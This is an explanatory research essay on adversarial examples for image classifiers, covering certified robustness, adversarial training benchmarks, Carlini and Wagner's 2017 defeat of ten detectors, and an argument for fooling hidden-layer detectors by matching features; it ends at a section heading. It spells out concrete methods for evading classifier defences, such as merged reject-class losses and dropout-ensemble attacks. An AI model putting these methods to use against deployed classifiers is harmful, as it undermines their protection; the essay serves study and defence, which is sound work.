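Randomised smoothing produces such proofs for L2 distances. It starts with an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, and works like this:

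1. The defender makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. The base classifier labels every copy.
3. The most common label becomes the answer. The procedure as a whole is the smoothed classifier.
4. From the share of copies with that label, the defender calculates a distance within which the answer cannot change.

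The proof depends on how much two clouds of noise overlap. If the attacker moves the image by an L2 distance $d$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. When $d$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds cover much the same images, so the votes can't change much, however strangely the base classifier behaves. Let $p$ be the share of copies labelled "panda" before the move, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. In the worst case the share afterwards is

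$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big).$$

"Panda" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which gives the certified radius:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius grows with the size of the majority:

| Share of copies labelled "panda" | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.58 |
| 99.9% | 0.77 |

The defender cannot test every possible noisy copy, so she estimates $p$ from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. The certificate therefore holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. The sample size also limits the radius, and a large sample takes a lot of computation for each image. If the classifier labelled all of 100,000 copies "panda", the lower bound at 99.9% confidence would be about 99.993%, and the radius would be about 0.95.

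A certificate guarantees only that the label is constant within the radius, so an image can be certified with the wrong label. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at the stated budget. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may still be easy to fool.

A certificate also doesn't cover larger changes, or changes such as rotation that alter many pixels a great deal. Even a guarantee in one of the two standard distances can be weak in the other. Changing each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, well outside the radius of 0.95 given above for a unanimous vote. More noise would extend the radius but make the pictures harder to recognise. A standard deviation of 1 is as large as the whole range from black to full brightness.

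Tramèr points out that a certified defence can fail to certify an input on which the classifier is robust. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

One model on RobustBench has both a proven lower bound on its accuracy under attack and an upper bound from actual attacks. It comes from a 2020 conference paper on verifiably robust networks, whose method calculates limits on each layer's values for all allowed inputs at once. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the model's provable accuracy is 32.24%, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%. The true figure lies between these bounds, which differ by about 40 images in a test set of 10,000. No future attack can bring this model below 32.24% at that budget, which refutes the claim that every defence can be driven to near zero. However, the model's accuracy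 on unaltered images is only 44.73%. RobustBench concentrates on defences without proofs, so this old entry may not be the best result that certified defences have achieved.

### Adversarial examples that nobody can find

Adversarial examples could also exist within the budget but be too hard to find. Garg and colleagues (2020) constructed learning problems where this happens. An attacker with unlimited computing time can find adversarial examples for their classifier, but one with a realistic amount of time would have to break standard cryptography to do so.

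A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose every image comes with a digital signature, a string of numbers that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier rejects any image whose signature doesn't match. Its owner can publish all its parameters, including the checking procedure. An attacker who alters the panda image needs a signature that matches the altered version. A matching signature exists, so there is an input that the classifier would accept and misclassify, but the attacker has no practical way to find it.

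Forging a signature would take longer than any attacker could wait, so Athalye and colleagues' objection to counting small delays as robustness does not apply here.

Ordinary photographs, however, don't come with digital signatures. Tramèr describes the problems in Garg and colleagues' work, and in related work by Bubeck and colleagues (2018), as "unnatural". Computational hardness can also work against the defender, because learning a robust classifier is itself infeasible on some constructed problems. There is little sign that hardness protects ordinary image classifiers. The k-Winners-Take-All defence, for example, only made the search for adversarial examples take more computation.

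### Adversarial training, the main partial counterexample

Adversarial training has no proof behind it, and attackers can evaluate everything about the model. It has still kept most of its claimed robustness. Mądry and colleagues express its goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner part stands for the attacker, who looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer part stands for the defender, who adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the average loss on the altered images. The defender trains for an attacker who chooses $\delta$ after seeing $\theta$.

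Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers use PGD to approximate the solution. In a typical recipe with a budget of 8/255, the developer attacks each batch of training images with ten PGD steps of size 2/255, then updates the parameters once. Stopping training at the right time also matters. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes "robust overfitting", in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then drops.

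The resulting model is an ordinary network with different parameters, with no rounding, random choice or long chain of computation to mask the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that gradient attacks on Mądry and colleagues' model succeeded on some images and failed on others, and they saw no sign of masking. We would expect these results if many of the images really had no adversarial examples near them.

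Later attacks have mostly produced results close to those of earlier ones. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 47%. An April 2026 copy of RobustBench lists it at 44.04%. BETA, an attack that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* derives in a different way, matches AutoAttack's results on adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small pictures in 100 classes, the newer attack MALT lowered the leading model's accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, according to RobustBench, a difference of one image in a test set of 10,000. All these methods are searches and could miss the same adversarial examples, but their similar results are far better evidence than a defender's own test with a single attack.

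Additions to adversarial training have a worse record. MeanSparse, introduced in 2024, suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal representations. Adding it to the leading CIFAR-10 model raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that used BPDA to get around the new component reduced accuracy to 73.10%, below the original model's 73.71%. The same thing happened with another CIFAR-10 network and with one trained on CIFAR-100. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%, because it uses the AutoAttack figure.

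The leading model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and was still first on RobustBench in the spring of 2026. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports higher figures from its own AutoAttack run, but its model does not appear on the copy of the leaderboard from that spring.

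| CIFAR-10 model | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | L-infinity, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Mądry and colleagues | L-infinity, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Verifiably robust network from 2020 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.64% (32.24% proven) |
| Ordinary training | L-infinity, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |
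| Wu and colleagues | L2, 0.5 | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| Best L2 model on RobustBench | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |

Even the best of these models gets about a quarter of the images wrong at a budget of 8/255. That would be a failure for anyone who needs every image to be safe, but it is far from the collapse that the general rule predicts.

### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. For the L-infinity budget of 8/255, the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. They were 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%.

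The best recent models have narrowed this gap by training on far more data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic ones, produced by image-generating models. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller version of their network on CIFAR-10 alone, it correctly classified 77% of unaltered images and 57% of images altered by a 40-step PGD attack. With nine generated images for every real one, those figures rose to 94% and 74%.

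Training against attacks also takes more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that using a ten-step attack multiplies the computation in each training step by nine, and their best model took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train. They fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however large the model and dataset became. Reaching that level with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. These figures are extrapolated from much smaller runs, but they suggest that more computing power alone will not make models fully robust.

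People seem to reach a similar limit. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. They estimate that about 10% of the attacked test images no longer fit their original labels, including a picture of a horse that no longer looked like one. For such images, a budget of 8/255 is already large enough to change what the picture shows, so the fixed-budget claim starts to become true for the same trivial reason as the unlimited-budget one. A classifier that gave all of these images their original labels would score higher on the benchmark, but its answers would arguably be wrong.

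The protection is also specific to the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited robustness under other distances. Adversarial training can also make a model worse at handling some natural disturbances. When Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images covered in heavy artificial fog, the ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. But fog is an unfavourable case, and adversarial training helps on average across the full set of such disturbances.

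### How much a failed attack proves

An attack with a fixed budget therefore cannot always be strengthened until a defence fails. Still, the failure of known attacks is only weak evidence that no allowed input breaks the defence. Athalye and colleagues explain that an attacker needs to show only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that there is none.

When a paper reports that all attacks on its defence failed, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the same attacks would have broken a bad defence. In a hypothetical set of 100 new defences, five are robust and 95 are breakable. If standard attacks break 57 of the breakable ones, 43 defences survive, and only five of those, or 12%, are robust. If more determined testing breaks 90 of the 95, ten survive and half of them are robust.

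*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, asks researchers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend as long as it takes to find the best attack. It says that tests using attacks that ignore the defence are of very limited use. Simple checks can add some confidence. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) studied a network trained to have small gradients, which is a reason to suspect gradient masking. The network's accuracy fell smoothly to 0% as the allowed perturbation grew, and an extended version of AutoAttack that used more than five times as much computation raised the success rate by only 0.08%. These results make masking less likely, but they cannot rule out a stronger attack that nobody has tried yet.

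## Ten detectors tested in 2017 and how each was defeated

By early 2017 several research groups had reported detectors that caught nearly every adversarial example in their tests. Many of those tests used the fast gradient sign method or JSMA, and only some groups had tried to fool the classifier and the detector together. That year Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack to retest all ten detectors from the first seven papers on detection.

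Three of the schemes train a network to recognise adversarial examples. Three use principal components, which break an image down into patterns found in the training data. Two compare images statistically with natural ones. Of the last two, one blurs the image and the other randomly switches off parts of the network. Both are meant to make an adversarial example lose its wrong label.

Carlini and Wagner first tested each detector against an attacker who didn't know it was there. They then usually tested it against an attacker with full knowledge of it, and in several cases against one with limited knowledge, who had to train her own copy. Every attacker used the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack and aimed for a chosen wrong label. Carlini and Wagner measured the average L2 distance between the original images and the nearest adversarial examples they could find, rather than setting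 a perturbation budget.

The average distance was 2.05 on an undefended MNIST network, which would change each pixel by about 7% of the brightness range if spread evenly over the image. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network it was 0.169, which spread evenly is less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale. A CIFAR-10 detector could therefore force an attacker to make changes several times larger, and still nobody would notice them.

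### Detectors trained on adversarial examples

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial examples. They argued that adversarial examples must differ statistically from the training images, since otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. They trained an ordinary network, made adversarial examples against it, and then trained a second network on the training images and the adversarial examples together. On MNIST, the second network put more than 99% of fast gradient sign images and 84% of JSMA images in the extra class.

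Carlini and Wagner trained their copy of the network, which had an extra class for adversarial examples, on examples from their own attack. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of the images from an attacker who didn't know about the defence and labelled half of the rest correctly, so the attack rarely succeeded. But the new network was still a classifier, so an attacker who knew about the defence could run the usual attack on it, targeting one of the ten digits. This succeeded every time, and the average distance from the original images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

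Hiding the parameters would not have helped much either. When the attacker had to work on a copy trained on different images, 98% of the examples still fooled the defender's network, at an average distance of 5.3. Without the defence, the same kind of transfer attack also succeeded 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.1. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks get past their approach, though they add that such attacks take more computation.

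In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) kept the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network that distinguished natural images from adversarial ones with over 99% accuracy. They also reported that the detector withstood a "second-round" attack, in which they altered the adversarial images again using the detector's gradient. The detector still caught them all, but it also flagged nearly every natural image altered in the same way. The second round therefore seems to have made images more likely to be flagged, when an attacker would be trying to avoid detection.

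Other results in the same paper suggested that the detector had learned to recognise one kind of noise. After training on fast gradient sign images with a budget of 0.03, it caught 99.97% of CIFAR-10 attacks at that budget but only 0.3% of attacks at a budget of 0.01. A detector trained on fast gradient sign images also did badly on JSMA images, and vice versa.

To attack the classifier and this detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one function with an extra "reject" class. If $Z_F(x)_j$ is the classifier's logit for class $j$ and $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's score, positive when it considers the image adversarial, the score for "reject" is

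$$\big(Z_D(x) + 1\big) \cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j.$$

The altered panda has logits of 3, 3.5 and 0, with the 3.5 for "gibbon". If the detector's score is 0.4, "reject" gets 1.4 × 3.5 = 4.9, which is higher than "gibbon". If the attacker lowers the detector's score to −0.4, "reject" gets 2.1 and "gibbon" has the highest score. Any image that the merged function labels "gibbon" therefore fools both networks. The function is close to linear, so one value of the constant $c$ can work throughout the search. The attack succeeded every time on MNIST, at an average distance of 2.31.

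Neither Grosse and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues had tested their detector against a strong attack on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner did so and found that, even against an attacker who did not know about the detector, both schemes could catch 70% of adversarial images only by also rejecting 40% of natural ones.

The third trained detector takes its input from a hidden layer. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small network partway through a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it on the values computed there, without changing the classifier. They tested their detector more thoroughly than most researchers tested theirs. One of their attacks followed a weighted mixture of the classifier's and the detector's gradients. With the right weights, it brought the detector close to chance while the classifier got less than 30% of the images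 right. They then trained a second version of the detector against this attack as the attack adapted, and that version stayed above 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

Carlini and Wagner describe testing the ordinary version. Their copy caught 99% of fast gradient sign and JSMA images, in line with the original claims. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best detector they could train caught 81% while rejecting 28% of natural images, although the attacker hadn't tried to avoid it. An attacker who knew about the detector and used the merged function always got through. The average distance rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals. In a separate transfer test on MNIST, 84% of low-confidence examples made against one copy of the detector also fooled another. Raising their confidence increased this to 98% and increased the distortion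 by 28%.

So access to a hidden layer helped the defender little here. The result is weaker evidence about the version that Metzen and colleagues had trained against an adaptive attack, although 70% accuracy at one small perturbation size would be a modest defence even if it held up.

### Blank borders on handwritten digits

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of images varies and ranks these components from most to least variation. In MNIST, the early components describe broad differences in the shapes of the digits, and the late ones describe combinations of pixels that hardly vary. Every image is a weighted sum of these components.

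Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) reported in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* that adversarial images contain abnormal amounts of the late principal components. Their detector divides the amount of each component by its usual spread among natural images, then measures how much the results vary across the last components, starting from the 700th of 784 for MNIST. It separated natural from adversarial digits perfectly. On CIFAR-10, it was also perfect against the fast gradient sign method, but against an iterative attack, a random adversarial image scored higher than a random natural one 92.8% of the time.

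They also tried to evade their own detector with an attack constrained to keep the variation within one standard deviation of the natural average. The attack failed to produce a single adversarial digit, and on CIFAR-10 it failed for 92% of images. The paper also reports that every fast gradient sign digit lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the natural average. That figure looks odd in hindsight and suggests that the natural images hardly varied at all by this measure.

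Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and found that the detector was in effect checking whether the image's border was blank. MNIST digits are centred, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 components consist mainly of these pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set. An ordinary attack adds a little brightness everywhere, including the border, and dividing by such a small spread greatly magnifies the change there.

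An attacker who knows that the detector relies on the blank margins of digit images can leave those margins unchanged. Carlini and Wagner restricted their search to changes in the early principal components and found adversarial digits that the detector accepted. The photographs in CIFAR-10 have no blank border, and Carlini and Wagner saw no detectable difference between natural images and those altered by their attack. Hendrycks and Gimpel had warned that future attacks might get past their detectors completely.

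Bhagoji and colleagues used the same idea about late components to build a defence that discards them. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017), they reported that reducing the number of dimensions halved the success rate of a range of attacks, including white-box ones, while lowering the classifier's performance by only 0.5 to 2%. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 networks of this kind on MNIST, keeping between 9 and 784 components. The network that kept 25 was the hardest to fool, and the attacker had to change images nearly three times as much to fool it as to fool the one that kept all 784.

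That gain was measured against a poor network. Principal components don't preserve which pixels are neighbours, so the defence has to use a fully connected network, in which every unit receives every input. An ordinary undefended convolutional network, which processes small patches of neighbouring pixels, was more accurate and harder to fool than almost any network the defence produced. To check whether the type of network was hiding a benefit, Carlini and Wagner also kept only the early components of each image, turned the result back into a picture and gave that to a convolutional network. This network was no more robust than the same kind of network without the reduction.

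### Principal components inside the network

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, looked for similar traces in the hidden layers of ImageNet classifiers. They found that some adversarial images had extreme amounts of the late components, and used this to build a detector that was more than 99% accurate. They abandoned it after realising that an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the traces from the late components and still get the wrong label, because those components contribute almost nothing to the network's answer.

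Li and Li's replacement summarises the values in each convolutional layer with statistics such as the minimum, the maximum and the quartiles, and passes these to a chain of simple classifiers, one per layer. They chose statistics with no useful gradient to prevent gradient attacks on the detector. The attacker did not need a gradient, because the detector performed poorly even against an attacker unaware of it. On MNIST, the first classifier in Carlini and Wagner's copy caught 62% of the unaware attacker's images and wrongly rejected 37% of natural ones. On CIFAR-10 it caught 56% and wrongly rejected 40%, barely better than rejecting images at random.

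Carlini and Wagner report false positive rates of 92% and 98% for the whole chain. These figures should be read with caution because the two papers describe the chain differently. Carlini and Wagner say it rejects an image if any stage does, while in Li and Li's design an image passes as soon as one stage classifies it as natural. This difference does not affect the poor result at the first layer.

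### Comparing whole sets of images

Grosse and colleagues also proposed an easier task, in which the defender has one set of images known to be natural and must decide whether a second set is all natural or all adversarial. A positive result would show that an attack was under way, but the test could not classify a single image on its own.

Grosse and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two sets lie. It is the largest gap between the two sets' averages for any function in a given family. To see whether the gap could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the images between the sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets lie at least as far apart as the original ones. If this happens less than 5% of the time, she concludes that the sets come from different sources. For most of the attacks and datasets they tried, Grosse and colleagues needed only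 50 adversarial inputs to reach this conclusion reliably, and never more than 100 for JSMA.

With images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, the test found no difference on MNIST in sets of 100, and none on CIFAR-10 even with the entire test set of 10,000 images. Because this is one of the most powerful tests for high-dimensional data, Carlini and Wagner took the result as a sign that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without major changes. Grosse and colleagues could still be right that the two distributions must differ, since a test can miss a real difference, but their argument puts no limit on how many images a defender would need to detect it.

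### Density in the last hidden layer

Kernel density estimation may have been the most plausible of the ten ideas. It was one of two scores that Feinman, Curtin and colleagues proposed in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). They assumed that natural images of a class lie on or near a smooth surface in the space of all possible images, and that an adversarial change pushes an image off it. They expected this surface to have a simpler shape in the network's last hidden layer, where the classes are already mostly separated. An altered panda image that the network classifies as a gibbon should then lie some distance from the real gibbon images in that layer.

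To measure this, the defender stores the internal representations of all training images. When a new image $x$ arrives and gets label $t$, she compares it with the training images $X_t$ that have the same label:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(s)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of values in the last hidden layer and $\sigma$, the bandwidth, sets how close counts as close. A training image with an identical representation adds 1 to the sum. One at a distance of $\sigma$ adds 0.37, one at $2\sigma$ adds 0.02, and anything much further away adds practically nothing. A high total means that the image has many close neighbours with its label, so the detector rejects images with a low total. (The formula printed in Carlini and Wagner's paper lacks the minus sign, which must be a slip, since the score would then grow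 with distance. Feinman and colleagues have it.)

The detector expected adversarial examples to have lower density than normal images, but on CIFAR-10 the reverse was usually true. Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with its nearest adversarial example, and the adversarial one had the higher density 80% of the time. In the last hidden layer, a truck altered to pass as an airplane usually looked more typical of airplanes than the original image did of trucks. A threshold that rejected many of the altered images would have rejected even more of the originals.

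Feinman and colleagues had found almost the reverse. In their CIFAR-10 tests, density fell for 92.4% of the images altered by a Carlini–Wagner attack. But they used the L0 version of the attack, which changes a few pixels by a lot, and the average L2 distance was 2.70. They also used a different network, which was 82.6% accurate, compared with 91.5% for Carlini and Wagner's. Either difference could explain the reversal. Other results from Feinman and colleagues suggest that the attack may matter. Density fell for 98.8% of images when an iterative attack continued well past the point where the label changed, but for only 76.4% when it stopped there.

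On MNIST the detector did work against the unaware attacker. To get past it, Carlini and Wagner added a second loss to their usual one:

$$\ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - m,\; 0\big)$$

Here $m$ is the median of $-\log \mathrm{KDE}$ over the training images. The loss falls as the density rises, and reaches zero once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images. They first ran the ordinary attack to get a misclassified image, then started from that image and lowered both losses together. Using two phases let them choose a different constant $c$ for each.

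The attack evaded the detector, but the average distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin noticing something wrong with the digits. The white-box attack estimated the density from a random sample of 100 training images. An attacker who had only 5% of the training set, none of which the defender used, succeeded at the same distance. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the detector does better on MNIST because it amounts to classifying digits by their nearest neighbours, and similar methods were already known to make MNIST classifiers harder to fool.

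### Blurring, dropout and an attack that failed at first

Li and Li's second proposal was to replace each pixel with the average of the three-by-three square around it before classifying the image. The blur removed the wrong label from 80% of the unaware attacker's low-confidence examples on MNIST. High-confidence examples survived the blur but needed about three times the distortion. Averaging nine pixels is equivalent to a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so an aware attacker can treat the blur as the first layer of the network and attack the combined network. This did not increase the average distortion.

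Feinman and colleagues' other score was much harder to beat. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Developers normally turn it off once training is over. Feinman and colleagues left it on, ran each image through the network 50 times, and measured how much the answers disagreed. If $F_r(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from run $r$, and there are $L$ runs, the uncertainty is

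$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} \|F_r(x)\|_2^2 \;-\; \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} F_r(x)\Big\|_2^2.$$

If every run gives "panda" a probability of 1, then $U$ is 0. If half the runs give "panda" a probability of 1 and the other half give "gibbon" a probability of 1, the first term is 1, the second is 0.5, and $U$ is 0.5. The detector rejects an image when $U$ exceeds a threshold. A natural image should keep its label when units are missing, but an adversarial example may lose its label because it was tuned to the complete network.

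Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and a threshold of 0.02. On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of fast gradient sign and JSMA images with fewer than 1% false positives. It caught 75% of the images from their own attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, which is unusual because CIFAR-10 is the harder dataset.

To simulate the aware attacker, they first used the method that had worked on the trained detectors, merging the classifier and $U$ into a single function with a "reject" class and attacking that. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. Less persistent evaluators might have stopped there and reported that the detector withstood a white-box attack.

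The trouble lay in the loss function. $U$ comes from the probabilities and not the logits, so once again no single value of $c$ suited the whole search. Carlini and Wagner gave up on merging the two and asked what would make $U$ small in the first place. It is small when every run gives the same answer. So they drew $K$ random selections of units to switch off, kept each selection fixed, and treated the results as $K$ separate networks with logits $Z_1$ to $Z_K$. The new loss adds up the usual one over all of them:

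$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

where $\ell_{Z_j}$ is the ordinary Carlini–Wagner loss computed on network $j$. An image that gets the target label from all $K$ networks will very probably get it from the next random selection too, and the detector then sees no disagreement. The attack never uses $U$ at all, and it works on logits throughout. It anticipates the averaging over random choices that Athalye and colleagues used a year later against random resizing.

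This version succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST the average distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people would notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose to 1.1, about five times the distance for an undefended network, though the changes were still invisible.

Examples made this way also fooled a second network, trained on other data, 90% of the time on MNIST, or 98% if the attacker accepted an average distance of 4.23. Carlini and Wagner count this in the defence's favour because dropout removed most of the large advantage that an attacker who knows about the defence normally has over one who has to rely on transfer. It did so because examples that survive random changes to one network are nearly as hard to find as examples that transfer to another. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only defence of the ten that they had not completely broken.

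Carlini and Wagner attacked the density score and the dropout score separately. Feinman and colleagues' main detector combined the two, partly because each caught images that the other missed. An attack designed to defeat only one score might not get past the combined detector.

### What Carlini and Wagner concluded

For six of the schemes, the results allow a direct comparison of how far the aware attacker had to move an image with and without the defence:

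| Scheme | Images | Average L2 distance, undefended | Average L2 distance, defended | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | MNIST | 2.05 | about 2.05 | none |
| Extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Detector on a hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
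| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | about fivefold |

The detectors trained on adversarial examples did worst. This did not surprise Carlini and Wagner, since an attacker who can fool one neural network can presumably fool two. They thought randomness was the most promising direction for further work, especially if someone could stop adversarial examples from transferring between networks.

Carlini and Wagner's main conclusion was that nobody knew of an intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from natural images. Each detector relied on a property of the adversarial examples its designers had made, such as faint brightness in the image margins or low density in the last hidden layer. Adversarial examples made with a different attack or from a different set of images lacked that property. The ten failures cover only properties proposed by 2017, so they cannot show that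 no separating property exists.

They also advised researchers on how to test new detectors. Fast gradient sign and JSMA are acceptable as a first check, but the main test should use the strongest iterative attacks available. Designers should then attack their own scheme with full knowledge of how it works, using a differentiable function that is lowest when the image fools both the classifier and the detector. They should also publish their code and test on more than MNIST, because schemes tested only on MNIST tended to fail on CIFAR-10, sometimes even against the fast gradient sign method. Most of the seven papers had followed none of this advice.

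The study covers only two collections of small images, so it never tested Li and Li's detector on ImageNet photographs, which the detector was designed for. Carlini and Wagner do cite earlier work suggesting that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack. The study measures distance only in L2, and an average distance doesn't show what share of images would be safe from an attacker limited to a fixed distance.

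Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of the ten schemes, even by asking, so they rebuilt those schemes from the descriptions. A faulty copy could make a good detector look bad. This seems unlikely for most of the trained detectors and for dropout, because the copies caught nearly all the fast gradient sign and JSMA images, as the originals had. The doubt is greater for Li and Li's chain of classifiers, because the copy differed from the original in its images, the attack used in training and apparently the rule for combining the stages.

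## Why a detector that reads internal representations can be fooled

Several of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017, including Metzen and colleagues' small network and the kernel density score, read a hidden layer of the classifier instead of the pixels. The early layers of an image classifier respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later layers respond to larger patterns that help tell the classes apart. An altered panda photograph that the network labels "gibbon" still looks like a panda, so it is reasonable to expect that its values in the later layers won't quite match those typical of either animal. Researchers still use this idea. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes one well-known detector as relying on the tendency of adversarial changes to push an image's features away from those of natural data.

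But an attacker who can change the label can often change the hidden values too, and can aim for the values a real photograph of a gibbon would produce.

### The matching argument

Let $h(x)$ be the internal representation at the layer that the detector reads, and let $D$ be the function that turns it into a score, so that $s(x) = D(h(x))$. The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a natural image $g$ of another class, say a gibbon, that the classifier labels correctly and the detector accepts.
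2. She looks for an altered panda $x'$, within her perturbation budget, for which $h(x') = h(g)$.
3. The detector computes $D(h(x')) = D(h(g))$. It accepted the gibbon photograph, so it accepts the altered panda.
4. The classifier's remaining layers also work from $h(x')$, so they label the altered panda "gibbon".

$D$ can reject $x'$ only by also rejecting the real gibbon. This is true whether $D$ is a neural network, a density estimate or a distance to a class average, and it remains true if the defender keeps $D$'s parameters secret or retrains it every day.

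An exact match is more than an attacker can expect, but a close one may be enough. Suppose that $h(x')$ lies within a distance $\delta$ of $h(g)$ and that the detector's score changes by at most $L$ for each unit that $h$ moves. Then

$$|D(h(x')) - D(h(g))| \le L\,\delta.$$

Suppose the gibbon photograph scores 0.4, the threshold is 1, $L$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 0.1. The altered panda then scores at most $0.4 + 2 \times 0.1 = 0.6$, so it passes the detector. For the same reason, the classifier still labels it a gibbon, provided that the gibbon class leads the others by more than the small mismatch can overturn.

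A defender could respond by making the score steeper. With $L$ at 20, the altered panda might score as high as 2.4, so the guarantee no longer holds. But a steeper score may also react to harmless differences between natural images, which raises the false positive rate. It can also help an attacker who knows the detector, because a small further change to the image may lower the score a lot.

### What a match costs

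The argument works only if a matching image exists close to the original panda, as its second step assumes. The distance between the two images depends on how strongly the layers before $h$ magnify small changes.

Take a feature that adds up the values of 100 pixels. It comes to 20 for the panda and 25 for the gibbon, a gap of 5. The attacker can close the gap by brightening each of the 100 pixels by 0.05, which is an L2 change of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.05^2} = 0.5$. The feature moved ten times as far as the image did, so its gain is 10, and the cost of the match is

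$$\text{input change} = \frac{\text{feature gap}}{\text{gain}} = \frac{5}{10} = 0.5.$$

With a gain of 1, the same match would take a change of 5, and anybody could see it.

A real representation has thousands of values, and the attacker has to move all of them that matter. For a linear layer whose separate directions have gains $\sigma_k$ and gaps $v_k$, the smallest change that closes every gap has length

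$$\sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{v_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2}.$$

Suppose the panda and the gibbon also differ by 1 in a direction with a gain of only 0.5. Closing that gap takes a change of 2, which raises the total change needed from 0.5 to about 2.06. Nearly all of that total comes from the small gap in the low-gain direction. A detector that relied on such directions could be hard to fool if the defender could find them and if natural images of different classes differed along them.

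The classifier's own weakness is a bad sign for the defender, though. The label depends on the image only through $h$, so a tiny change to the pixels that turns "panda" into "gibbon" must move $h$ across the boundary between the two classes. In the last hidden layer of a well-trained network, the classes tend to lie far apart, which suggests that the features are also sensitive to small changes in the pixels. This does not prove that the attacker can reach the features of a typical gibbon, because the features may be this sensitive only in the directions that change the label. Experiments are needed to find out how close she can get.

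### Feature matching on photographs
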